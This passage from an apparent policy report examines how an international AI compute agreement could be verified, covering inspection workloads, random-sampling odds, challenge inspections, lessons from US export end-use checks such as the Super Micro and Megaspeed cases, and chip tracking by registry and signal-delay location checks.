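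Yearly visits to 3,000 sites would take roughly four times the IAEA's current field effort, and yearly visits to 15,000 sites about 21 times. Scher and Thiergart are right that this would not be easy, but the number of buildings alone does not make full coverage impractical, at least if the agreement exempts sites with fewer than a few thousand chips.

### Money, staff and closed doors

Governments can afford an inspectorate of this size, but they may not pay for it on time. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that late payments, some from major contributors, forced the organisation to use up its reserve fund by October 2025. Even when full, the fund covers only about five weeks of work. Madden, a safeguards evaluator at the IAEA, writes in *Viewpoint* (2026) that the agency's safeguards work is also under financial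 strain. An AI inspectorate that depended on yearly contributions from states would have the same weakness, which is one argument for a levy on chips.

Skilled staff would be harder to find than money. If one inspector in each team of four had to understand how developers train large models, inspecting 3,000 sites would take 100 to 290 such people. Paying 100 of them as much as senior engineers at leading AI companies would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. An €800 million budget could cover that if governments were willing to pay these inspectors several times as much as other international officials.

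Inspectors would also be hard to keep. The OPCW limits most careers there to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already drives experienced people away. A similar limit at an AI inspectorate would also worry AI developers, because an inspector who had spent seven years inside their data centres would be a valuable recruit for a competitor. Training would take more time than it does for chemical inspectors, whose procedures date from 1997 and largely still work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspectors to revise their procedures continuously because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

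Commercial secrecy is a serious problem for the workload check but a smaller one for the chip count. The chemical industry has valuable processes to protect, and it still receives about 200 inspections a year. An inspector learns little about a model from reading serial numbers but could learn a great deal from auditing a training run. Sealed rooms and coarse power meters might prevent this, but they are still being designed or tested.

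More money and better tools would not get inspectors into a site that a government refuses to open. Suppose states exempted 1 per cent of 3,000 sites on grounds of national security. If each of those 30 sites had 5,000 H100s, their 150,000 chips could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days. Inspecting the other 99 per cent more thoroughly would not make up for missing these sites.

The IAEA offers no precedent for opening such sites in the countries that matter most for AI. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers, including the United States and China. In those states, the IAEA's conclusions cover only material "in selected facilities", according to its results for 2024, and weapons sites remain closed to it.

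New START is the better precedent because it let Russia and the United States inspect each other's nuclear bases. Diplomats and military officers negotiated the visits in such detail that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, they agreed on the inspectors' flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". Each government accepted the intrusion because it got the same access in return.

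The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for managed access. At a sensitive site, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers, and inspectors may have to choose a limited number of rooms at random. This could work well for a classified data centre that supposedly contains no AI chips. Inspectors could open the racks they chose with the screens off and the labels covered, since they would only need to recognise the hardware. If the building did hold AI chips, covered screens would be much less acceptable, because inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing.

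Governments can also stop inspections they once allowed. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused and suspended the treaty in February 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads for parts of 2024, which was hard to confirm or rule out without inspectors on the bases.

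The IAEA (2026) stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026. By June, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) had noted with "grave concern" that the agency could not reach any conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities. An interruption of that length would be worse for an AI agreement, since a few thousand chips can finish a forbidden training run in days. Access therefore looks like the tightest limit on inspections, ahead of skilled staff and well ahead of money.

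### How soon inspectors would have to return

Nuclear inspectors decide how often to visit partly based on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon. According to an IAEA (2026) report on Iran, the agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month. Chip counts could follow a similar timetable, with visits every month or every quarter, because a missing chip, like missing uranium, would still be missing when inspectors arrive.

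A chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as before it. A cluster of 5,000 H100s running at half its peak 8-bit speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 2.3 days. If a five-day visit and a 2.3-day run each fall at a random time of year, the chance that they overlap at all is 7.3/365, or 2 per cent.

More frequent visits help only at small sites. For each gap between visits, the table shows how many H100s a site could have and still be unable to finish a run before the inspectors returned:

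| Gap between visits | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 32 | 3,200 |
| Three months | 127 | 12,700 |
| One month | 380 | 38,000 |
| One week | 1,650 | 165,000 |

Weekly visits to 3,000 sites would take 52 times as many person-days as yearly visits, and the operator of a site with 5,000 chips could still finish a banned run between visits. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would give inspectors more time to catch a banned run, but it would have allowed some of the most capable models of 2026.

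Even a visit during a run might not expose it, since an operator with some warning can pause the job. Inspectors who rely on observing the job while it runs would have to be on site almost permanently.

Records and monitors can let inspectors check a whole year in one visit. If a network tap has been producing hashes of the site's traffic all year, and a sealed meter has logged its power use, inspectors can arrive in December and ask the operator to account for a day in March. The time between visits then matters mainly for how soon the other parties learn of a violation. Operators would have to keep the underlying data for longer than that gap, which for large training runs could mean storing many saved copies of a model. Inspectors would still discover some violations too late to stop them. If a party learns in December that a rival trained a banned model in March, it has proof of a violation,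 but the rival has already had the model for nine months.

### What visits to a random sample would reveal

An inspectorate too small to visit every site could choose some at random, and the operators would not know in advance which ones. Suppose it visits *n* of *N* declared sites, and *d* of them are breaking the rules. Any one violator escapes a visit with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. When *d* is small compared with *N*, the chance that all of them escape is roughly that number multiplied by itself *d* times, so

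chance of visiting at least one violator ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ

A visit may also fail to expose a violation. If it succeeds with probability *q*, each violator's chance of exposure falls from *n*/*N* to *qn*/*N*, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *qn*/*N*)ᵈ. For 300 visits among 3,000 sites, the results are:

| Sites in violation | Chance of visiting at least one | Chance of exposing at least one, if half of visits succeed |
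|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% |

A sample of visits is therefore likely to find widespread cheating but likely to miss a single offending site. A state that needs only 5,000 chips can keep them at one site, which has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a visit that year. If the state needs 100,000 chips and spreads them over 20 sites, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, inspectors will probably visit at least one. Splitting a run across sites to avoid attention from satellites also makes the state easier to catch with random visits.

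It could avoid that by putting all 100,000 chips in one declared site, so inspectors should not give every site the same chance of a visit. If they visited the 100 largest sites every year and used their other 200 visits on a random sample of the remaining 2,900, they would always visit the single large site. Their chance of visiting at least one of 20 small violating sites would fall only from 88 to 76 per cent.

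Nuclear inspectors make a similar choice. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency works out how each state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each route would take. It sets higher detection goals for faster routes and for the most sensitive material, and spends more effort there. It also uses random selection to keep the number of visits down. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to rank sites by how quickly they could complete a forbidden training run.

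Inspectors need many more visits to be confident of finding a violator when there are only a few. To have a 95 per cent chance of visiting at least one of 20 violators, they would need 417 visits. If each visit exposed a violation only half the time, they would need about 835 to have the same chance of exposing one. If there were only one violator, they would have to visit 2,850 of the 3,000 sites to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching it. If visits exposed violations only half the time, even visiting every site once would give only a 50 per cent chance of exposing it.

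Repeating the sample helps when a violation lasts. If inspectors drew a new sample of 300 sites each year, they would have a better than even chance of visiting one permanent violator within seven years. Recently visited sites should remain eligible for each draw, since an operator that knew its site was exempt could safely cheat until the next round.

Whether these odds are good enough depends on what a violator stands to lose or gain. A 10 per cent risk might deter a company that faces a ruinous fine, but it might not deter a government determined to build a secret project if success would give it a decisive lead.

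The formula also assumes that inspectors can visit any site they draw. If a state could refuse some visits or delay them for a few months, it would do so at the sites where it had something to hide, and the calculated chance of detection would be too high.

### Sampling the chips inside a building

The arithmetic for sampling chips is the same as for sampling job records. If 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing, 300 random checks will find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time, almost regardless of the size of the site.

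Smaller losses are much harder to find. If five chips were missing from a hall of 5,000, 300 checks would have a 27 per cent chance of finding the loss. An operator that removed five chips from each of a thousand sites would have 5,000 for a secret site. Inspectors who visited every site would certainly find some of these gaps, but each would look like a few failed chips with poor paperwork. They would have to compare small discrepancies across the whole country to see the pattern.

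The 95 per cent figure applies only if inspectors choose individual chips at random, which is inconvenient because chips come in servers of eight. Opening a server and checking all eight is much quicker, and 38 servers would provide just over 300 chips. But if the operator had taken six whole servers (48 chips) and left convincing replicas in their place, a random choice of 38 out of 625 servers would include a replica only 31 per cent of the time.

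Choosing 300 chips individually would mean opening about 244 servers. At half an hour per server, two pairs of inspectors would need more than seven days. In a five-day visit they could open only 160, even if they did nothing else, and would have an 83 per cent chance of finding a replica. Quick electronic identity checks on the other servers could raise that chance, provided the inspectors trusted the keys in the chips.

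These results also affect what value of *q* is reasonable. A visit might well have a better than even chance of exposing a missing 1 per cent of chips, but 50 per cent would be a very optimistic estimate of its chance of detecting a training run that ended months earlier at a site with no independent records.

### Sites that nobody declared

The sampling formula covers only declared sites. Even visiting all 3,000 of them would give no evidence about buildings a state has not declared, unless the accounts at a known site don't add up.

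Inspectors can verify what a country declares and still take years to establish what it left out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, and OPCW inspectors verified its destruction. They also found inconsistencies in the declaration, and have listed 26 unresolved issues since 2014. But they could not establish what was missing until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Visits, documents and interviews since then have confirmed that his government deliberately left out important parts of the programme. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved, and its teams had visited 20 of them by March 2026.

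So inspectors had known for a decade that the list was incomplete but could not complete it. Data-centre inspectors could face the same problem. If factory records showed that a country had received 200,000 more chips than it had declared, inspectors would know that something was wrong, but not which building to visit.

The IAEA treats the two questions separately. According to the European Union's statement, it concluded for 2025 that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether another 63 states, which had granted it the same wider powers of access, had undeclared material or activities. The agency looks for such activities through short-notice visits and work at headquarters, including the analysis of satellite images. It bought more than 2,800 of these images in 2025.

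### Challenge inspections

When outside evidence points to a particular building, inspectors need the right to go there quickly. Under the wider powers that many states have accepted, the IAEA can enter a location within 24 hours of asking, and sometimes within two hours. It used this right 183 times in 2018, out of 3,011 verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

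The Chemical Weapons Convention is slower. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, but the host has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before it must let inspectors into the site. The difference between two hours and four and a half days would matter for a secret data centre, because ten pairs of workers could clear 5,000 H100s from a hall in about 21 hours if each pair can remove a server in 20 minutes. The cooling plant and a power supply built for 6 MW would be harder to remove. The treaty also requires the host to start recording vehicles leaving the site soon after the inspectors arrive in the country. An AI agreement would need the same rule, and inspectors would need to take over at the exits as soon as they reached the site.

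Delay can defeat an inspection even when the government is cooperating. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The area was unsafe, so the two sides postponed the visit, and the OPCW advised the new authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When its team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. Chips are smaller than gas cylinders and can be used again as soon as they are installed in another building.

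States may also be unwilling to request an inspection. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention used its right to demand a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such rights tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Accusing a rival strains diplomatic relations and may reveal how the accuser learned of the site. A search that finds nothing also embarrasses the state that requested it.

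### Who should inspect, and what should happen between visits

The Uppsala analyses compare how past treaties dealt with these problems. They draw on the university's database of 99 verification arrangements in just over 30 arms-control agreements, the latest from 2015. About 60 people worked on the data over two days in April 2026, so the results are preliminary. They describe what the treaties provided for, which may differ from how the provisions worked in practice.

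Two rival states in a treaty usually inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that members inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements in bilateral treaties, compared with 53 per cent of those in treaties with more members. The others used an international body. Such bodies handled only 21 per cent of all the arrangements, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges to a suspected violator. Chennery and colleagues think this suggests that institutional credibility matters when relations are hostile. An international inspectorate also saves states from having to visit one another, which would become unmanageable with dozens of members.

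Bilateral treaties, however, tend to have stricter rules. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on criteria such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happened automatically. START I scored 59 and New START 57. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that could kill millions but has no agreed system of verification, scored 19. Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so the exact scores mean little, but only very odd weights would close a gap of about 40 points. They attribute the gap more to politics than to the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union were equally keen to inspect each other and equally able to insist on it.

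An agreement between the United States and China might therefore give inspectors deeper access than a global one, but it would not cover data centres in third countries. A global agreement could cover those sites, perhaps with weaker inspection rights. Wan and colleagues expect deep access to AI systems to be hard to obtain in any case, and think reporting duties and inspections in response to specific triggers are more likely.

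International bodies also use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The IAEA maintains nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and was receiving data remotely from 165 facilities in 2023. Stationing inspectors at sites instead would take many people. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside one Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. The same arrangement would take 90,000 inspectors at 3,000 data centres, or 1,500 at only the 50 largest.

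Each kind of inspection covers a different part of the problem:

| Method | Best use for data centres | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | Chip counts, audits of records, care of equipment | The operator can prepare |
| Random visits | Deterring violations that involve many declared sites | A single violator will probably escape |
| Challenge inspections | Searching a suspected undeclared site | Someone has to identify the site and be willing to ask |
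| Continuous monitoring | Recording what happens between visits | Needs equipment that both sides trust |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, along with reports generated by the machines and shared voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and visit others in response to anomalies or a state's request. The frequency calculation supports relying mainly on monitoring, because no affordable schedule of visits could keep up with runs that last two or three days.

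They would also let certain anomalies trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation. This would remove much of the political difficulty, but it would make the inspectorate's workload depend on the quality of its sensors. The site-wide power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day. At 3,000 honest sites, that would mean three false alarms a day, or about 1,100 a year. If each led to a visit of 20 person-days, the visits would occupy 146 inspectors full time, even if each inspector spent 150 days a year in the field. The inspectorate would have to settle most alarms remotely, by asking the operator for the relevant job records, and send a team only when the operator's answer did not explain the reading.

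## What have on-site checks of exported AI chips shown?

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visits some foreign buyers of AI chips to check that they still have the chips and are using them as promised. These visits, called end-use checks, are the closest existing practice to a data-centre inspection. US prosecutors say smugglers have already tried to cheat one of these checks.

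### How an end-use check works

BIS can check whether a buyer is a genuine company before it licenses an export, or check the buyer after the goods arrive. It uses the same process for all the goods it controls. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how this process worked in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when many checks concerned goods that might end up in Russia or Belarus.

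A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky deals and chooses which to check. The specialist then tries to get the licence, the waybill, the invoice and a description or picture of the goods, so that the officer knows what to look for. The officer visits the goods' final destination and checks that the buyer can account for them and is using them as the licence allows.

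The officer then recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or had no office at its stated address.

Export control officers based at US embassies and consulates make most of the visits, and special agents sent from the United States cover some of the other countries. Staff of the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, also do some checks. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, warned in a study of firearms exports that BIS had no guidance on separating the conflicting duties of promoting exports and checking them. An AI inspectorate would face a similar conflict if it borrowed staff from ministries that promote their countries' AI industries.

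US export law still applies to goods after they leave the country. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can fine foreign companies that break it, and the Department of Justice can charge people and seek their extradition. But American officers have no police powers abroad, so they arrange visits through the embassy and the host government, and a buyer can refuse to let them in. BIS then puts the buyer on an internal watch list for closer screening, and may add it to the public Unverified List, which makes it harder for the buyer to get American goods. BIS's leverage therefore depends largely on whether the buyer wants more of those goods.

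Surprise is not part of the standard process. BIS specialists notify the host government, the company or both before a visit.

### Few officers and incomplete records

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. BIS does not break the total down by product, and there appears to be no public figure for the share that concerned AI chips.

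According to a House bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, there were 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, many of them responsible for several countries. The head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and asked for money to raise that number to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler, 2026). According to Mondaq, the 40 extra posts would be for export control officers. Congress had already paid for some new officers, which may explain part of the rise from 11 to 25. Kessler described the agency's enforcement resources as "spread too thin".

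The 11 export control officers made about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. That is 147 each, or about three a week, including travel and paperwork. Two inspectors would need just over three days to examine a sample of 50 servers, so most of these visits must have been much less thorough than a proper chip count. Visiting 3,000 data centres every year would require 400 or more inspectors, far more than even 65 officers.

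The auditors criticised BIS for checking less than 1 per cent of the items exported each year. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its authority, and that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. This is fair, because the share of risky shipments it checks would be a better measure. But BIS also rejected the auditors' recommendation that it work out how many high-risk shipments it should check.

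Officers made 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus in the two years the audit covered. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable because they found signs of a breach, and 94 unverified because they failed to complete the check. BIS cites the nearly 20 per cent that were not favourable as evidence that the checks work. The checks did identify suspicious buyers, but unverified results were about two and a half times as common as unfavourable ones. An AI agreement would need rules for unverified checks, because a state could otherwise prefer an inconclusive visit to an incriminating one.

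There is also no way to tell how many of the 544 favourable ratings were mistakenly given to violators. Without that number, BIS cannot use past checks to estimate *q*, the chance that a visit to a violator exposes the violation, which the earlier calculations for random visits depend on.

BIS also kept poor records. The auditors examined 157 of the checks, including all the unfavourable and unverified ones. For 111 of them, the central database lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. For seven, specialists could not find any supporting documents, even the officer's summary of the trip. Specialists sometimes left photographs or emails out of the files they sent to the supervisors who decided the final rating. Most of the sample were problem cases, so the rate of missing records may not apply to all checks, but evidence matters most in those cases because a government accused of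 cheating on an AI agreement would demand to see it.

Follow-up was also slow. BIS told the auditors that a company should go on the watch list within days of an unverified check, but in one case this took 706 days. Specialists had left 15 companies off the list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them.

### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against three men linked to Super Micro, an American company that builds AI servers. One defendant was a co-founder and board member, another a general manager in its Taiwan office, and the third an outside broker. BIS calls the case the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

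The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that three men sent servers with restricted chips to China through a company in South-East Asia, which claimed to be the servers' final user. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price of standard H100 servers, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly ten weeks.

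To hide that servers were missing, the defendants allegedly placed thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be keeping its stock. Super Micro's own auditors inspected one warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants later reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, after the broker and an associate had moved labels and serial number stickers onto them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment also describes one defendant posing as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

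US authorities arrested two of the men on the day they announced the charges, when the third was still a fugitive. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors still had to prove the accusations, and in September Avellar and Grunewald were still describing the conduct as alleged. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Super Micro said it was cooperating with the investigation and that the alleged conduct broke its policies.

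It is unclear from the announcement whether the replicas deceived the government's inspectors. If the allegations are true, the defendants expected inspectors mainly to look at boxes and read labels, and had enough warning to prepare. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, and an inspectorate with access to such cameras could have seen the work as it happened, which is some evidence for the value of continuous monitoring.

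The warehouse setting made the alleged deception easier, because nobody expects a server in storage to be running. In a working data centre, the replicas would draw no power, produce no heat and fail an electronic identity test. An AI agreement would still have to cover warehouses, because some of the chips already sold are not yet installed. Inspectors could unpack a random selection of servers there and switch them on.

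Avellar and Grunewald also propose a test that needs no site visit. BIS would choose chips at random from a register and tell the buyer to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A buyer with only fake chips would fail, and one whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Embassy staff would need training to recognise a fake chip or a swapped serial number. Under a treaty, the chips could go to the inspectorate's local office.

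### The check on Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It has reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023 for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) gives a chronology of the case. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

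The two departments did not say in the statement which premises the agents entered, how many chips they saw or whether any were missing, so the public cannot tell whether the check found evidence of smuggling, missed it or found everything in order. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had paused its own inquiry and that no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026.

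Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that the imports continued after the date when Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off. At the average price implied by the company's reported purchases, $787 million would buy more than 20,000 GPUs. Even if Nvidia stops selling to a buyer, the buyer may still find other sellers.

The US government added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List in late November 2026 (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026), about 17 months after the check. Suppliers need a special licence to sell controlled American goods to companies on that list. House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

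Prosecutors often have good reasons to keep evidence secret while they build a case. Under an AI agreement, however, the other parties might assume a violation if they heard nothing after an inspection. They would need a deadline for at least a basic finding, such as whether the declared chips were present, and a rule that a criminal investigation in one country could not delay that finding.

### Remote use and the rule of 16 November 2026

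An end-use check can find every chip in the right building and still miss the most important fact, who is using them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of an earlier US export rule, Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, explains that a customer can use an AI chip from anywhere over a network, unlike a missile, which has to be where its owner wants to use it. The chip analyst Dylan Patel says in the same discussion that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google.

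Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 5,000 H100s, installs them where it promised and rents them all to a developer in Beijing. An officer who checks the serial numbers will find nothing missing. The officer would have to examine contracts, payments and user accounts to learn who is renting the chips, and the customer named there might be a shell company.

In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) required licences for exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there, even when the chips were going to another country. This covered chips for a Chinese company's own data centre abroad, but left open the question of rented chips.

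The new rule addresses renting directly. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes two main requirements. First, suppliers need a licence for any data centre anywhere that serves companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, if the computing power exceeds a threshold. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence. Second, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports. The rule took effect on 19 November.

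The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, which would draw around 0.9 MW and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. Like the limits in MIRI's draft treaty, it is based on computing power, not building size. It is almost 50 times MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

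BIS wants to stop companies in these countries from training advanced models on American chips. The rule tries to do this mainly by requiring checks on who the customer is. It demands "robust due diligence", which includes finding out who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data-centre companies and chip exporters would do most of this work, since BIS has few staff.

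Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt. The customer's name is not enough to show that the exemption applies, so someone has to check the workload.

A treaty could make the customer's nationality less important by holding each state responsible for all the chips on its territory. Malaysia, for example, would have to declare a large training run in its data centres even if the customer was Chinese or American. This would work only if the countries with large data centres joined. Otherwise a member state could rent chips in a country outside the treaty, and inspectors searching the member's own territory would never find the run.

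### What carries over to an agreement between states

End-use checks give inspectors practice in comparing paperwork with hardware abroad, and the Super Micro case gives them a specific deception to prepare for. Both are much less useful for the workload check. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection highly for locating chips, but they give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. They give a medium rating to audits of the computing that cloud companies provide to each customer, but export enforcers do not yet use these audits.

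The checks also depend on US law and US control over chip supply. A company that refuses a visit risks losing access to Nvidia's chips, but this threat is weaker against a state that makes its own chips or already has enough for a secret project. The United States does not offer other countries visits to its own data centres in return, and a rival would almost certainly demand them in a treaty.

China may provide the most relevant test. BIS authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies in December 2025. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, Kessler said in July that the buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of purchase, but he did not say whether any had taken place. If inspections go ahead, American officials would check advanced AI chips in China with the buyers' consent. That consent would cover only particular chips, which is much narrower than the Chinese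 government opening all its AI data centres to inspectors.

Access in China may also be slow. At a congressional hearing reported by Lokmat Times, lawmakers asked about delays to end-use checks there. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, said he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being blocked for extended periods, but agreed that delays of a year would be unreasonable.

Elsewhere, BIS can often rely on the host government for help. Singaporean officials took part in the Megaspeed check. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked the country to make sure servers reached the data centres they were meant for (Taipei Times, 2025). But under an AI agreement, the host government might be the suspect. It could do everything the Super Micro defendants allegedly did, and also control the customs records and the inspectors' police escort.

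As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have held a trial inspection of a data centre for an AI agreement. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that such an agreement could use. A trial would not need a treaty. A willing company could hide 50 chips in a hall of 5,000, or run an undeclared training job, and let inspectors look for the hidden chips or the job. Repeated trials would give the first real estimates of how long a visit takes and how often it exposes a violation.

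## Would it be easier to track the chips than to inspect the buildings?

Inspectors who tracked chips would follow each one from the factory until its owner destroyed it, whereas export officers start with a buyer's paperwork and try to find the chips. The inspectors would then know how many chips existed and who was responsible for each, which they could not learn from searching buildings.

### From factory to data centre

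AI chips come from a small number of plants, so keeping inspectors at all of them would take far fewer people than visiting thousands of data centres. Fabrication plants print dozens of processors on each silicon wafer, memory makers produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging plants join the two and test the result. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all the memory in 2025.

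The packaging plant is a good place to register a chip, because it first becomes a finished unit there. Inspectors could check the plant's figures against its supplies. Each H100 uses five working memory stacks, so a plant that received a million stacks could have made at most 200,000 H100s. If it registered only 190,000, it would have to account for the other 50,000 stacks.

The count has to be accurate because a few wafers can supply a secret project. One wafer holds about 60 processors of the H100's size, so 84 wafers could yield 5,000 processors if they all worked. Many do not work, so a dishonest manufacturer could hide good processors by overstating the number of faulty ones. If it made a million and reported that 50 per cent were faulty when the true figure was 45 per cent, it could divert 50,000 good ones. Inspectors would need to test the rejects or guard them until they were destroyed.

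The chips become harder to follow after packaging. Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia's chips pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then often through one of a few large distributors, and finally through many small resellers. Each sale is another chance to smuggle them, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise.

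A register of owners would have to record each of these sales. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a first step in testimony or analysis dated June 2025: CNAS (2025) suggested that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. MIRI's draft treaty would add advance approval of moves and certified destruction of broken chips. Inspectors could then calculate:

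missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in storage or transit − chips destroyed

Inspectors could track chips without entering a data centre, but their findings would only be as reliable as the records. Avellar and Grunewald give export documents a low rating as evidence of location, because companies can forge them or hide behind complicated ownership structures.

Governments can also track shipments. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This may catch a smuggler on the way to a warehouse, but a tracker in the packaging can't show where the server goes after someone unpacks it.

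### Timing a chip's replies

A chip that is running and connected to a network can provide evidence of its location. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in an on-site identity test, and times the reply. Export specialists call this ping-based or delay-based location verification.

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply takes *t* seconds and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

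*d* ≤ *vt*/2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The signal must travel both ways and cannot go faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, so the chip can be no more than 600 km away. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, which would lower the limit to 400 km. Beijing is about 4,300 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 28 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

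Busy networks also delay replies, so the server would repeat the test and use the shortest time. Several servers in different places would narrow the area further. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning is less suitable because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

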